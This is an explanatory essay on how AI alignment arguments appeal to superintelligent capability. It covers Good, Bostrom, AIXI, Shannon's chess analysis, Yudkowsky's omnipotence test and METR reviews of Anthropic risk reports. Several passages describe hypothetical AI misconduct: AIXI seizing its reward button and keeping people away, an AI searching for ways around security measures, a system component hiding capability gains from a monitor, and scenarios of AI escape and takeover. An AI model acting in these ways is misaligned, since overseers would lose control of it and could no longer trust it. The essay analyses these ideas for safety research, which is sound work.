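# Appeals to superintelligent capability in arguments about AI alignment

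## The form of the argument and the terms it uses

AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals that their designers and users intend. Much of the writing about it concerns systems that nobody has built yet, so writers cannot run them to see what they do. When the question is whether an AI could do something, such as break out of a sealed computer or learn what people value, many writers reason that a sufficiently intelligent system could. This reasoning is an appeal to superintelligent capability. Writers use it to support both threat models, which are accounts of how an AI system could come to cause serious harm, and proposals for preventing that harm.

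The idea of such a system is older than most of modern AI. The statistician I. J. Good begins the abstract of *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) by claiming that human survival depends on building one early. He defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever, in a passage that Vinge quotes at length in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). Since designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design better machines, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow.

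The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* similarly defines a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. Sotala starts from this definition in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* Bostrom distinguishes three kinds. A speed superintelligence thinks faster than humans, a collective superintelligence combines many smaller intellects, and a quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter. In ordinary use, the term means a system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.

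### A threat and a solution with the same support

Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), an earlier and much shorter paper, contains both uses of the appeal within a few pages. To illustrate the danger, Bostrom lists technologies that a superintelligence would be likely to develop, including weaponry "probably capable of safely disarming a nuclear power". He expects this weaponry, without giving a design for it, because he thinks a superintelligence would be far better at research than any human and would therefore master molecular manufacturing and whatever that makes possible.

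On safety, Bostrom considers the worry that people might word a goal badly and get something they did not want. He answers that they could enlist the superintelligence to determine "the real intention of our request", again on the grounds that it would reason better than people do. He gives no method for this either, which is unsurprising in a paper that calls itself a cartoonish sketch.

Both arguments have the same form: a superintelligence far exceeds humans at intellectual work; task *T* is largely intellectual work; so a superintelligence could do *T*. The conclusion is part of a threat model when *T* is "disarm a nuclear power" and part of a safety plan when *T* is "work out what people meant". Anyone who accepts one version and rejects the other needs a reason based on the tasks or the system's motives, because the appeal to intelligence is the same in both.

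Good had already given the hopeful version of the argument in his paper, where he wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The machine that creates the control problem would also tell us how to solve it, but only if it were motivated to help, which its intelligence does not guarantee.

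### Four premises

"A superintelligence could do it" is short for at least four claims, and a writer can have good evidence for one but none for another.

1. The possibility premise: physical and mathematical law allow the task to be done at all.
2. The discovery premise: the evidence and experiments available are enough to find a way of doing it.
3. The timing premise: the system in question will have the needed capability at the time that matters.
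4. The use premise: the system would in fact do the task, with the means it has.

For the weapon, possibility requires that some physical device could find and disable every warhead, including those on submarines, before anyone launches one. Discovery requires that a designer could work out how to make that device from present knowledge, running whatever tests are needed. Timing requires that the AI system in the scenario, rather than a successor decades later, is good enough to be that designer. Use requires a motive to disarm the country, as well as factories, materials and enough freedom of action to build the device.

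The premises change when the argument is about the real intention of a request. Possibility now requires that there be a fact about the intention to find. Bostrom suggests asking how people would have evaluated the outcomes if they had deliberated for a very long time with better memory and more intelligence, and it is not obvious that this question has a single answer. Discovery depends on how much of that answer a system could recover from what people write, say and do. Use requires that the system report its finding honestly and act on it. Bostrom does not rely on intelligence to ensure this. He writes in the same paper that the choice of the system's top-level goal is "of the utmost importance", however many other decisions people hand over.

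Threats and solutions differ most in how much timing matters. A weapon that arrives ten years later than expected is still a threat, unless defences have improved in the meantime, but a proposed solution usually fails if it arrives late. If a system must be superintelligent before it can work out what people meant, and a badly worded goal is already dangerous at that level, the system has to work out what they meant before it acts on the goal.

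### The gap in symbols

Write *C*(*S*, *t*) for the capability of system *S* at time *t*, and treat capability for the moment as a single number. Possibility and discovery together amount to a claim about the task alone:

there is some level *c* such that any system with capability of at least *c* can do *T*.

A claim about a particular system needs something more:

*C*(*S*, *t*) ≥ *c*.

The second line does not follow from the first, and calling *S* a superintelligence does not help much. If *h* is the level of the best humans, calling *S* a superintelligence means that *C*(*S*, *t*) is well above *h*. The level *c* might be just above *h*, in which case the system clears it easily, or so far above *h* that no system built this century will come near it. We need to know something about *T* to tell which is the case. Even if the system clears *c*, it follows only that it could do the task,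 and the claim that it would do so still depends on the use premise.

A second error comes from confusing two claims that differ in word order. "For every feasible task, some level of capability is enough" allows *c* to be different for each task. "Some level of capability is enough for every feasible task" is far stronger, because it requires a single value of *c* to be enough for all of them. Establishing the weaker claim task by task does not show that one system can do all the tasks, as it would have to in a scenario where an AI designs a weapon, deceives its operators and runs a covert supply chain.

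There may also be no *c* at all, because a plan may require better performance than any level of intelligence can achieve. The gap between human performance at a task and the best possible performance is called headroom, and *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) describes two ways for it to be small. Some tasks, such as playing tic-tac-toe, are so easy that humans already do them almost perfectly. Others are so hard that even a superintelligence could not be very good at them, and the paper argues from chaos theory that many long-range predictions are of this kind. It adds that many tasks undoubtedly still have ample headroom, so whether a task has too little has to be argued case by case.

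In *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence* (2014), a review of Bostrom's 2014 book, the computer scientist Ernest Davis objects that the book treats intelligence as a one-dimensional, potentially infinite quantity. He argues that parts of the argument weaken without this idealisation. For example, he points out that if one machine runs ten times as fast as another, the slower machine can do anything the faster one can, given ten times as long. Extra speed therefore doesn't expand what a machine can eventually do.

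That is right, but some contests have a time limit. Vinge asks the reader to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. He has little doubt that, over years of the prisoner's time, the prisoner could come up with "helpful advice" that happened to lead to freedom. The prisoner is no cleverer than a human, so speed alone can support a premise about timing, which is sometimes the premise a threat model needs.

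### Two strengths of "superintelligence"

Heninger and Johnson use "superintelligence" differently from Bostrom, to mean something with arbitrarily high cognitive ability, or an arbitrarily large amount of computing power and memory, that is still bound by physical laws. They say so openly and note that weaker notions exist. Their choice has a good reason behind it, because if even an arbitrarily capable system cannot do something, no lesser system can.

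Any limit on superintelligence in the stronger sense, an arbitrarily capable system, also applies in the weaker sense, a system much better than every human, but abilities don't necessarily carry over. Even if an arbitrarily capable system could design a working nanofactory from textbooks without a single experiment, a system merely much better than every human chemist might not be able to. An argument therefore equivocates if it defines superintelligence in the weaker sense to make its arrival plausible, then relies on the stronger sense to say what it can do.

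Davis accuses Bostrom of assuming that large intelligence entails "virtual omnipotence". In Bostrom's scenarios, Davis writes, there seems to be essentially no limit to what a superintelligence could do just by virtue of being one. Bostrom's 2003 paper begins with a system that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field, and only three sections later that system would "quite possibly" be able to bring about almost any possible outcome.

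Bostrom does offer a partial argument for moving from the weaker definition to the stronger one. A superintelligence could build better hardware and improve its own source code, so the first system to meet the weaker definition might soon far exceed it. He suggests that the step from roughly human-level AI to full superintelligence could take days. If that is correct, an argument can move from the weaker sense to something nearer the stronger one without confusing the two, but it then depends on a forecast about how fast and how far self-improvement goes, which needs its own evidence.

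Davis also doubts that power grows in proportion to intelligence. Bostrom points to the spectacular power that humans gained from a comparatively small increase in brain size and complexity. Davis replies that the much larger increases before humans appeared had no such effect, and asks what would follow if a supercomputer were to people what an elephant is to a mouse.

Sotala separates two questions that participants in this dispute tend to conflate: how much more capable than humans AI could become, and how much time and how many resources that would take. Sotala grants that prediction has real limits, but observes that this doesn't mean humans are anywhere near them. On this view, AI could still improve substantially on human intelligence, and nobody can rule out that it would do so in a relatively short time. This conclusion supports the weaker sense of "superintelligent" and does not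 depend on the stronger one.

### From Laplace to 2025

The stronger sense has the longer history. In 1814 the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew every force in nature and the position of every thing at one instant, and could analyze all of it. For such an intelligence, he wrote in *Essay on probabilities*, "nothing would be uncertain". It only predicts and has no goals. The machine Good described in 1965 was less powerful but could act, at least by designing its successors. In 1993 Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, distinguished "weak superhumanity", a human-like mind running fast, from a "strong" kind that is hard to describe at all, and argued that confining either would fail. In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, debated with the economist Robin Hanson whether AI would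 make a sudden leap in ability. The essays by the two men and their colleagues include Yudkowsky's "Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion". Bostrom's 2014 book developed the possibility of such a leap at length. The most recent full statement is *If anyone builds it, everyone dies*, by Yudkowsky and Soares (2025). Its publisher's description compares a conflict between humans and superintelligences to a chess game between the world's best players and a modern program.

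A picture this vivid can supply some of the persuasive force that should come from the premises. In *The tyranny of the god scenario*, the economist Michael Wulfsohn (2018) describes having been convinced that an intelligence explosion would suddenly produce a machine with complete power over humanity, whose abilities people could neither imagine nor counter. If asked for a probability, Wulfsohn would have said much less than 50%, but the scenario still dominated Wulfsohn's thinking. Other possibilities, such as humans keeping direct control of the machine or a slow climb from human-level AI to superintelligence, "felt much less real". The scenario influenced which topics produced ideas and what seemed worth doing more than it influenced any stated estimate.

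Working on other scenarios in detail made the idea less compelling to Wulfsohn, who came to take seriously that better minds might have more memory and speed without having concepts permanently beyond human reach. Such minds would be roughly like very strong colleagues rather than gods. This is one person's introspection. Wulfsohn suspects that many people in AI safety have felt drawn to the idea in the same way, but does not claim to have evidence that it has led them to bad decisions. A commenter on the essay replied that most people working on extreme risks from AI did not hold the extreme version of the idea.

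### AI in December 2026

Current systems are strong but very uneven. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced the benchmark in October 2025, when the best agent scored 2.5%. The current leader, announced in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), scores 41.3% and has also solved two open problems in the physics of black holes. Yet models are still inconsistent even on questions that people find easy. *Humanity’s First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 such questions, and the five best answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. Those five averaged 86% when a model had to be right every time across repeated runs and close variants of a question,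 and mistakes in visual perception made up 73% of the wrong answers. A model that falls short of a professional on more than half of ordinary freelance projects is not a superintelligence even in the weaker sense. But the best score on those projects rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in about a year, so "current systems cannot do it" is a poor reply to a timing premise. A system can also be far above *h* in theoretical physics and below it at counting the coffee mugs in a picture, which counts against treating *C*(*S*, *t*) as one number. A timing premise therefore needs evidence about the particular task.

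## Assuming unlimited capability when designing or testing a system

Computer scientists often assume unlimited capability without expecting anyone to build such a system, so these arguments don't need a timing premise. They give an imaginary system as much knowledge, computing power or choice of action as they like, sometimes more than physical law allows. A theorist may do this to find out what a problem consists of, and a designer may do it to check that a system would withstand the worst opponent imaginable. Both methods are sound, but their conclusions hold in only one direction, and people often wrongly infer the reverse.

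### Chess with unlimited computing power

Unbounded analysis means working out how to solve a problem given unlimited computing power before asking how to solve it with real computers. Chess is a good example, because people argued about whether a machine could play it long before anyone could explain how.

In the 1830s a showman named Maelzel exhibited the Automaton Chess-Player in American cities. It was a figure in Turkish costume that sat at a box of machinery and beat nearly everyone. Edgar Allan Poe went to see it many times and published an essay about it in April 1836, which *April 1836 (Texts)* (Pollin, 1997) reprints. Poe concluded correctly that a man was hiding in the box, but he argued partly from the premise that no machine could play chess. He compared the Automaton with Charles Babbage's calculating machine. He reasoned that we can imagine wheels and gears carrying out a calculation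 because each step follows necessarily from the one before, whereas no chess move follows necessarily from the last and the opponent may make any legal move. Poe thought this proved, before anyone looked inside, that the Automaton's operations were "regulated by mind, and by nothing else".

His description of chess is accurate, but he wrongly supposed that a machine could play only if each move followed from the last. It needs only a fixed procedure for choosing among the available moves. *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (Shannon, 1950) gives one. The machine lists every legal move in the current position, then every legal reply to each, and continues until every line of play has ended. Every line ends because fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move make a draw. The machine labels each final position +1 if White has won, 0 for a draw and −1 if Black has won, then works backwards.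 A position with White to move gets the highest label that White can reach from it, and a position with Black to move gets the lowest label that Black can reach. The machine then plays a move with the best label for its side. The opponent's freedom to choose makes no difference, because the machine already has an answer to every reply.

Shannon knew nobody could run this. A typical position offers about 30 legal moves, so one move by each side gives roughly 10³ possibilities, and a game of 40 moves gives 10¹²⁰ variations. A machine that checked one variation every microsecond would need over 10⁹⁰ years to choose its first move. (The division actually gives about 10¹⁰⁶ years, so Shannon's figure understates the time.) He also considered a dictionary that lists the right move for every position, which would need around 10⁴³ entries.

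The exhaustive search was still useful. It cleared up Poe's confusion by showing what kind of work playing chess is, and it defined "the best move" exactly. It also suggested what a practical program might look like. Shannon proposed the same backwards calculation, but looking only a few moves ahead and replacing the true labels with a rough score that counted a queen as 9, a rook as 5 and a pawn as 1, with small corrections for things like doubled pawns.

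Shannon's 1950 paper didn't provide a program that could beat a strong player. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, by 3.5 points to 2.5. *Deep Blue* (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2001) reports that the machine used 480 special chess chips and averaged 126 million positions per second in its longer searches during the match. At that speed, exhaustive search would still take about 10¹⁰⁴ years to choose the first move, even if every position examined settled a whole variation.

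The progress came mostly from learning which lines of play could be left out. By Shannon's figures, six moves by each side produce around 10¹⁸ lines of play, which would take about 250 years to search in full at Deep Blue's average speed. Deep Blue covered that depth in about three minutes, in large part because of alpha-beta pruning, which abandons a branch once it clearly can't affect the choice of move. Deep Blue then followed selected lines much further, because its designers had noticed that strong human players calculate deeper than any uniform search could reach. After an earlier version lost to Kasparov in 1996, the team spent most of its time on the scoring function, which grew from about 6,400 features to over 8,000. Shannon's exhaustive search uses none of these methods and doesn't need a scoring function.

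So the unbounded solution supports only a weak possibility premise, that perfect play is mathematically possible, whether or not it is physically achievable. It did not show when a machine would beat the best human, which is much easier than playing perfectly.

Poe's second argument errs in the opposite direction. The Automaton sometimes lost, and he thought a pure machine would always win, since the principle that let it win one game could be extended to win them all. Shannon called this "a clear 'non sequitur'", because it treats a machine that always wins as no harder to design than one that wins occasionally. Poe had a point about the principle, since exhaustive search does play perfectly. But he inferred from it that an inventor who could build a chess machine at all would have gone on to perfect it, which ignores how much more difficult that is. Someone who argues that a better AI could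 do all of a task because AI can do some of it is making the same inference, and needs to say what the extra performance would require.

### AIXI, and two ways to miss the problem

The best-known unbounded solution in alignment research is AIXI, computer scientist Marcus Hutter's definition of an ideal agent. Yudkowsky (2015) calls it "the perfect rolling sphere of advanced agent theory", comparing it to the frictionless objects in physics textbooks.

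In each round, AIXI outputs an action, then receives an observation and a numerical reward. Its hypotheses about the world are all the computer programs that could turn its actions into observations and rewards. A program *q* that is ℓ(*q*) bits long starts with a weight of 2^(−ℓ(*q*)), so each extra bit halves the weight and simpler explanations count for more. After each round, AIXI drops the programs that don't match what it has observed. It then picks the action with the highest expected total reward up to some horizon, averaging over the remaining programs and assuming that it will keep choosing in the same way.

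No computer, however large, can run AIXI, because running it would require determining which programs eventually produce an output and which run forever, and no program can do that in general. A cut-down variant considers only programs below a fixed length that finish within a fixed time. It could run on a real computer in principle, but even a limit of 300 bits, less than forty characters of text, leaves over 10⁹⁰ programs to consider.

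AIXI is useful in alignment because it is completely defined, so people can say exactly how it would go wrong. It maximises a reward signal. Suppose its designers send the reward by pressing a button whenever they like what it has done. If AIXI learns that it could seize the button and keep people away from it, and that this would bring more reward than doing the work, it will seize the button. It would probably also understand what the designers had meant the button to reward, but that understanding wouldn't change what it maximises. AIXI is therefore an example of a system that meets every premise about ability and still fails the use premise.

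The definition of AIXI also places the agent outside the world, with only actions going out and observations and rewards coming in. AIXI therefore can't properly represent its own computer as an object that someone could drop an anvil on. If we remove the boundary between the agent and the world, we no longer have a complete definition, even with infinite computing power.

Yudkowsky, who defends unbounded analysis, also warns of two ways it can fail. One is to simplify away the hard part of the problem. Suppose an AI wants to build a successor with the same goals. With unlimited computing power, it could simulate each candidate exactly, look at everything the candidate would do, and approve or reject it. But an exact simulator has to be larger than the thing it simulates, and people usually want a successor that is more capable than the original. The simulation approach therefore leaves out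 the hard part, which is how to trust a mind whose actions one can't predict.

Yudkowsky's remedy is to make whatever the model left out an explicit requirement. Here, the AI must approve its successor by general reasoning, without knowing each thing the successor will do. Researchers who tried this version, replacing the simulation with an unlimited search for logical proofs, found that they still didn't know how to build such an agent. This result was more informative than the easy answer because it showed what they were confused about.

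The other failure is to give the hard part a symbol and never define it. A theorist might try to repair AIXI's anvil problem like this:

value of an action = expected reward through its effects on the outside world + *X*

where *X* is the value of everything the action does to the agent's own hardware. Unless someone says how to calculate *X*, the formula doesn't specify a program, even for a computer of unlimited size. It is like a chess program whose main routine has the name "find the ideal move" and no contents. The way to catch this is to ask whether a programmer with an infinitely fast computer could start typing. Many appeals to superintelligent capability would fail this check. "A superintelligence would work out the details" plays the part of *X* whenever the details are what the argument is about.

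A fair objection to the whole method is that engineers often build working programs before anyone understands the problem. They have trained neural networks to recognise faces without anyone first writing down, for an unlimited computer, what makes two pictures show the same person. Chess needed Shannon's insight, but that doesn't mean every problem needs an equivalent one. A defender can reply that engineers could test face recognition by letting it fail thousands of times, while a system able to cause a catastrophe may not allow many failures. This reply shows why understanding would be valuable for alignment, but it doesn't show that unbounded analysis is the best way to get it.

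### An opponent without limits

Cryptographers use unlimited capability differently. They give it to an imaginary attacker and ask whether a cipher would survive.

The one-time pad does. The sender and receiver share a secret key *k*, a random string of bits as long as the message *m*. The sender combines the two bit by bit, writing 0 where the bits match and 1 where they differ, which gives the ciphertext *c* = *m* ⊕ *k*. The receiver combines *c* with *k* in the same way and gets *m* back. For any other message *m*′ of the same length there is exactly one key, *k*′ = *c* ⊕ *m*′, that would have produced the same ciphertext, and that key was just as likely as the real one. So intercepting *c* leaves the odds of every message where they were:

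*P*(*m* | *c*) = *P*(*m*).

If a six-letter message is encrypted with a one-time pad, whose random key is as long as the message, an attacker who tries every key will recover ATTACK, RETIRE and every other six-letter string. More computing power doesn't help, because the ciphertext contains no information about which of these is the right message. Most everyday encryption uses short keys instead. An attacker with unlimited computing power could break it, so it protects people only because real attackers have limited power.

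The pad's guarantee holds only if the key is random, secret and never used twice. If the sender reuses the key, an attacker can combine the two ciphertexts to cancel it out, since *c*₁ ⊕ *c*₂ = *m*₁ ⊕ *m*₂. The proof also assumes that the attacker has unlimited computing power and nothing else. An attacker who can photograph the pad or bribe the clerk doesn't need to break the cipher. A guarantee against an opponent with unlimited computing power therefore doesn't cover one with unlimited access. The superintelligence in a typical threat model has a good deal of both computing power and access.

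In worst-case reasoning, let *U* be the set of everything an unlimited opponent could do, and *R* the set of things a real opponent can find and carry out. Everything in *R* is also in *U*, so a design that survives every action in *U* also survives every action in *R*. But if some action in *U* defeats the design, that doesn't show that a real opponent could defeat it, because the action may not be in *R*.

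Chess is a good test case because it has a precise notion of an unlimited opponent. Under perfect play, every position is a win for White, a win for Black or a draw. Shannon imagines a game between two players of "unlimited intellect", Mr. A and Mr. B, who look over the board for a moment before one resigns or they agree a draw. For such players, the smallest winning advantage is as good as mate in one. If you have a worse position but a method of defence that holds against Mr. B, it will also hold against Kasparov or a beginner. If Mr. B would beat you from that position, it would still be foolish to resign against a human for that reason, since the win might depend on a long sequence of exact moves that your opponent will never find.

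Another of Shannon's examples qualifies this inference. He changes the rules of chess so that a player may pass, and proves that White can always get at least a draw. If White has a winning first move, White plays it. If not, White passes, and Black faces the same position in mirror image, so Black has no winning move either. But the proof doesn't show what White should play after that, so a human playing White could still lose every game. The safe direction of the inference therefore applies only when the defender can actually carry out the method, as a clerk can use a one-time pad with a pencil. A formal proof that some safe AI design is possible would not by itself give developers a design they could build.

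### The omnipotence test

Yudkowsky applies worst-case reasoning to the AI system itself. *Omnipotence test for AI safety*, a page on the explanatory website Arbital, asks the designer to suppose that an AI suddenly knew every fact and could bring about any outcome it chose. If the code would then lead to disaster, only the AI's ignorance or weakness was keeping people safe, and the designer should have written different code. Yudkowsky treats any such behaviour as a bug, however unlikely the conditions that would trigger it.

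He compares it to a rocket. Suppose NASA found that four planets lining up would crash its software and blow up the engines. Engineers would conclude that this scenario had exposed a serious fault in the program, even if the planets weren't due to line up for a century.

Following this rule, Yudkowsky would rather have an AI detect its own new capabilities and pause until somebody approves them. The common alternative, in which programmers watch for unexpected gains in the AI's power and press a pause button, assumes that no gain can happen faster than a person can react. He also prefers a list of permitted kinds of plan to a list of forbidden ones, because the AI then has to ask before using any new kind of plan, however many it suddenly discovers. He counts an AI's search for a way around a security measure as a design failure, even if everyone expects the search to find nothing.

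Builders can still use estimates of the AI's actual capabilities to add a second line of defence. For example, after designing an AI that doesn't want unapproved contact with the outside world, they might also put its hardware inside a metal cage that blocks radio signals. They plan each safeguard as if the other will fail.

The NASA comparison is convincing for software that crashes on a legitimate input, because a correct program shouldn't do that and fixing it is usually practical. Engineers don't hold everything to this standard, though. Every bridge would collapse under a heavy enough load, so engineers design for the heaviest plausible load, add a margin and post a weight limit. Unlike a bridge, an AI that would gain by getting past a restriction may well search for the one situation in which it can, which makes that situation more likely than it looks. The test is therefore strongest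 against designs that give the system a reason to work against its operators, and weaker as a demand that a system perform well under any conditions. Yudkowsky concedes that an AI might have no safe way of using unlimited power. He asks only that it notice that something strange has happened and shut itself down.

Passing the test doesn't show that an AI would be safe with less knowledge. Safety against a strong chess opponent carries over to weaker ones, because the stronger opponent can do everything they can. But an AI with less knowledge can make mistakes that it would avoid if it knew more. Imagine a medical AI that cares only about its patients' health. If it were omniscient, it would never prescribe a drug to someone with an undiagnosed allergy to it. With ordinary knowledge it might, and the patient could die. Yudkowsky's wording allows for this, because he wants the AI to stay safe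 *even if* it became omniscient, which makes the test an addition to ordinary safety requirements. Still, anyone who hopes to make a system safe by giving it more knowledge also has to deal with the harm it could do before it has that knowledge.

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano raised a different objection in the comments on the Arbital page. Many proposed systems have several parts, and one AI might check another's work to keep the system safe. Christiano asked whether passing the test requires a system to stay safe even if one part becomes omniscient while the others stay as they were. He thought this would be nice to have but "pretty ambitious", and he didn't expect large differences in power to appear unnoticed by the AI systems that design new ones. Whether to design for such differences therefore depends on how likely they are, which is an empirical question. He also anticipated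 the reply that if a design fails at some large enough difference, nobody should trust the real difference to be small enough. He didn't find this compelling in cases where designers can say fairly precisely how small is small enough.

Yudkowsky replied that he did want safety in that case. If a system behaves dangerously when part A gets too far ahead of part B, its designers should have built it to detect the gap and limit A or suspend everything. He asked Christiano to name the mechanism that would otherwise keep the system safe. A later comment pointed out that Christiano had called the scenario unlikely, not safe.

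As that comment shows, Christiano is arguing about *R*, the gaps that will really occur, and Yudkowsky is arguing about *U*. Yudkowsky's suggestion is attractive because checking the gap between two parts could take little effort and would remove the need to forecast it. But if A gets ahead quickly and has any reason to hide it, a check built for ordinary conditions may miss the change, and the designers would again have to estimate how far ahead A could get before anyone notices. Christiano's approach has a similar weakness, because someone has to keep measuring the gap. If they can do that reliably, his approach requires much less than Yudkowsky's and gives the same protection in practice.

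### Safety arguments that rest on limited capability

AI companies currently argue that their models are safe partly because the models' capabilities are limited, which the omnipotence test rules out. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) assesses the danger that the company's own models cause a catastrophe through misalignment. It argues first that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to do harm without anyone noticing. It also argues that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely and that the company's safeguards would probably prevent much of the harm.

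Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed this argument for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities. Their best guess in October was that the risk as of July had indeed been low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their review was fairly lightweight and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report.

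The omnipotence test drops the premise that the models are limited, and the reviewers' confidence depended mostly on that premise. This doesn't mean that the July models were dangerous, just as a chess position that Mr. B would win isn't necessarily lost against Kasparov. Jurkovic and colleagues were judging real systems, and a system that can't carry out a catastrophic plan won't carry one out, whatever its goals. In terms of the four premises, they were denying a timing premise. But that denial applies only to particular models at a particular date, and somebody has to establish it again for each new model.

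Assuming anything less than unlimited capability requires an upper bound on what a model can do, and upper bounds are getting harder to find. In June, before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5, METR (2026) ran the model on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model METR had previously evaluated could solve. It also sometimes misread detailed instructions, and on an open-ended research task it focused on the wrong measures of success. These mistakes are evidence that the model has limits, but they don't show where the limits are. METR reported that the tasks could not give an upper bound on the model's capabilities, and that getting one from testing alone would require developing more hard tasks. Relying partly on past trends and a small amount of information from Anthropic, it judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier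 research projects lasting several weeks.

The margin also seems to be shrinking. When METR (2025) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, it based its judgement partly on Opus 4's limited capabilities. A year later, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considered a different danger, that AI systems could take over AI research. METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but it thought the models had plausibly crossed their early warning threshold.

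Yudkowsky would rely first on a design that is safe however capable the system is, and second on estimates of its actual capability. Nobody has yet shown developers how to build such a design, so they rely on the estimates. This is defensible while the estimates are good, but developers can argue from limited capability only as long as testers can show that the limits exist.

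## Predicting that a smarter system will win without saying how

People who warn about superintelligence usually can't say how it would defeat us, and many argue that they don't have to. They compare humanity to a beginner at chess, who can be sure of losing to a champion without being able to predict any of the champion's moves. The beginner can be sure because we have a record of who beats whom at chess, but nobody has such a record for humanity and a superintelligence.

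### Knowing the result but not the moves

In his essay *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky imagines Kasparov playing a lesser grandmaster, Mr. G. Yudkowsky is too weak a player to tell the two apart by their moves. To predict either player's next move, he can only pick the one that looks best to him, so he makes the same guess for both. His belief that Kasparov is better affects only his forecast of the result. He expects Kasparov to win, and a win for Mr. G would count against that belief.

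*Vingean uncertainty*, an explanatory article on the same idea, precisely explains the difference between the two forecasts. Suppose you write down a probability for each move that Deep Blue might make, and a second player, RandomBlue, draws its moves at random from your list. On every turn, your expectations for the two players' moves are identical, but you expect to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue. A strange move from RandomBlue is probably bad, but if Deep Blue makes one, it has probably found something you missed.

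Chess ratings put numbers on this. Players gain points when they win and lose points when they lose, and if one player leads another by *D* points, the leader's expected score per game is

*E* = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*D*/400)),

where a win counts 1 and a draw ½. Equal players each expect 0.5. A lead of 400 points gives 1/1.1, or about 0.91, and a lead of 800 gives 1/1.01, or about 0.99. The formula contains no information about openings, tactics or how either player thinks.

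The Elo formula even predicts results between players who have never met. If A leads B by 400 points and B leads C by 400, A should score about 0.99 against C. People want to make a similar prediction about how a superintelligence would fare against an opponent it has never faced. But the Elo prediction relies on A, B and C playing the same game and being connected by a chain of results. The formula also becomes hard to check when the ratings are far apart. It gives a casual player rated 1,100 an expected score of about one in 1.3 million against a program rated 3,550. Nobody has played enough of these games to test that number, and the casual player is probably more likely to win because the program crashes than by playing well.

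Ratings don't transfer to other activities either. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* points out that they give real probabilities of winning but mean little outside competition. Even in chess, they mostly describe play in the positions that players normally reach. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* describes a blocked position in which White has extra pieces that can't do anything. A person can see that it's a draw, but Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, evaluates it as clearly winning for White until its search reaches the fifty-move rule. Ratings also assume that both sides start with all their pieces, and a large enough material handicap can make the lower-rated player the favorite.

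In Yudkowsky's second example, a friend drives him to the airport through a city he doesn't know. He can predict that they will arrive without being able to predict any of the turns. For that he has to know that his friend wants him to catch the flight, plans well enough to get there and knows the roads. What the friend wants is part of the use premise, which is easy to overlook in chess because we take for granted that Kasparov is trying to win.

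A commenter on the essay found this less remarkable than Yudkowsky did, pointing out that if you set a thermostat to 20°C, you can predict the temperature of the room without knowing when the heating will come on. You can make that prediction because you know how a thermostat works, whereas you can predict that Kasparov will win from his record, even if you know almost nothing about how he does it. We don't have a superintelligence whose workings we could study, or a record of its contests with humanity. *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, a page from the online companion to Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It*, nevertheless moves directly from Stockfish to AIs that steer the real world. It concludes that the smarter these AIs are, the easier it is to predict that they will achieve their goals.

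### Strategies that nobody can list

*Cognitive uncontainability* (Yudkowsky, 2015) names the other half of the argument, our inability to foresee the moves. An agent is cognitively uncontainable when we can't hold all its possible strategies in our minds or say precisely what it can and can't do. This depends on the observer and the domain. A strong chess program is uncontainable for a novice within the game, but the novice still knows that it won't knock the board over.

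Some domains, such as tic-tac-toe, are too small for this to happen, because people can already play them perfectly. But Yudkowsky warns that every game takes place inside a much more complicated world. A tic-tac-toe program would have options beyond the moves on the grid if it could use its transistors as a radio, get onto the internet and offer a bystander twenty thousand dollars to punch its opponent.

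An agent is strongly cognitively uncontainable when it knows facts that we don't and can use them to form plans that we wouldn't recognise as good. Yudkowsky gives the example of people in the 11th century who want to cool a house. They would understand a plan to run cold river water over the surfaces inside. But if they saw only an unexplained sketch of an air conditioner, they would have no reason to think it would work, because they don't know how pressure affects temperature or that electricity can drive a compressor. Similarly, we might not recognise a superintelligence's winning plan even if we saw it.

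The example is a good reply to anyone who says a thing is impossible because they can't imagine how to do it, but it doesn't show that the thing is likely. An 11th-century builder who reasoned this way would have been right that later people might cool houses by a method the builder couldn't imagine. The same reasoning would have allowed a wheel that drives a mill forever with no wind, water or animal to turn it, which physics forbids. The builder's ignorance left both possibilities open but gave no basis for estimating how likely either was.

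Being unpredictable does not make an agent likely to win. Yudkowsky notes that a system can be less competent than a human overall and still surprise us, because it searches among options that people find hard to think about.

A defender could use history to estimate some probabilities. Modern science has better solutions to many 11th-century problems, and people of the time wouldn't have recognised most of them, which is a fair reason to expect surprises. But the inventors of the air conditioner drew on centuries of accumulated discoveries and didn't have better brains than people in the 11th century. The example is therefore mainly about knowledge, and the defender still has to show that a superintelligence could acquire the knowledge it needs in the time it has.

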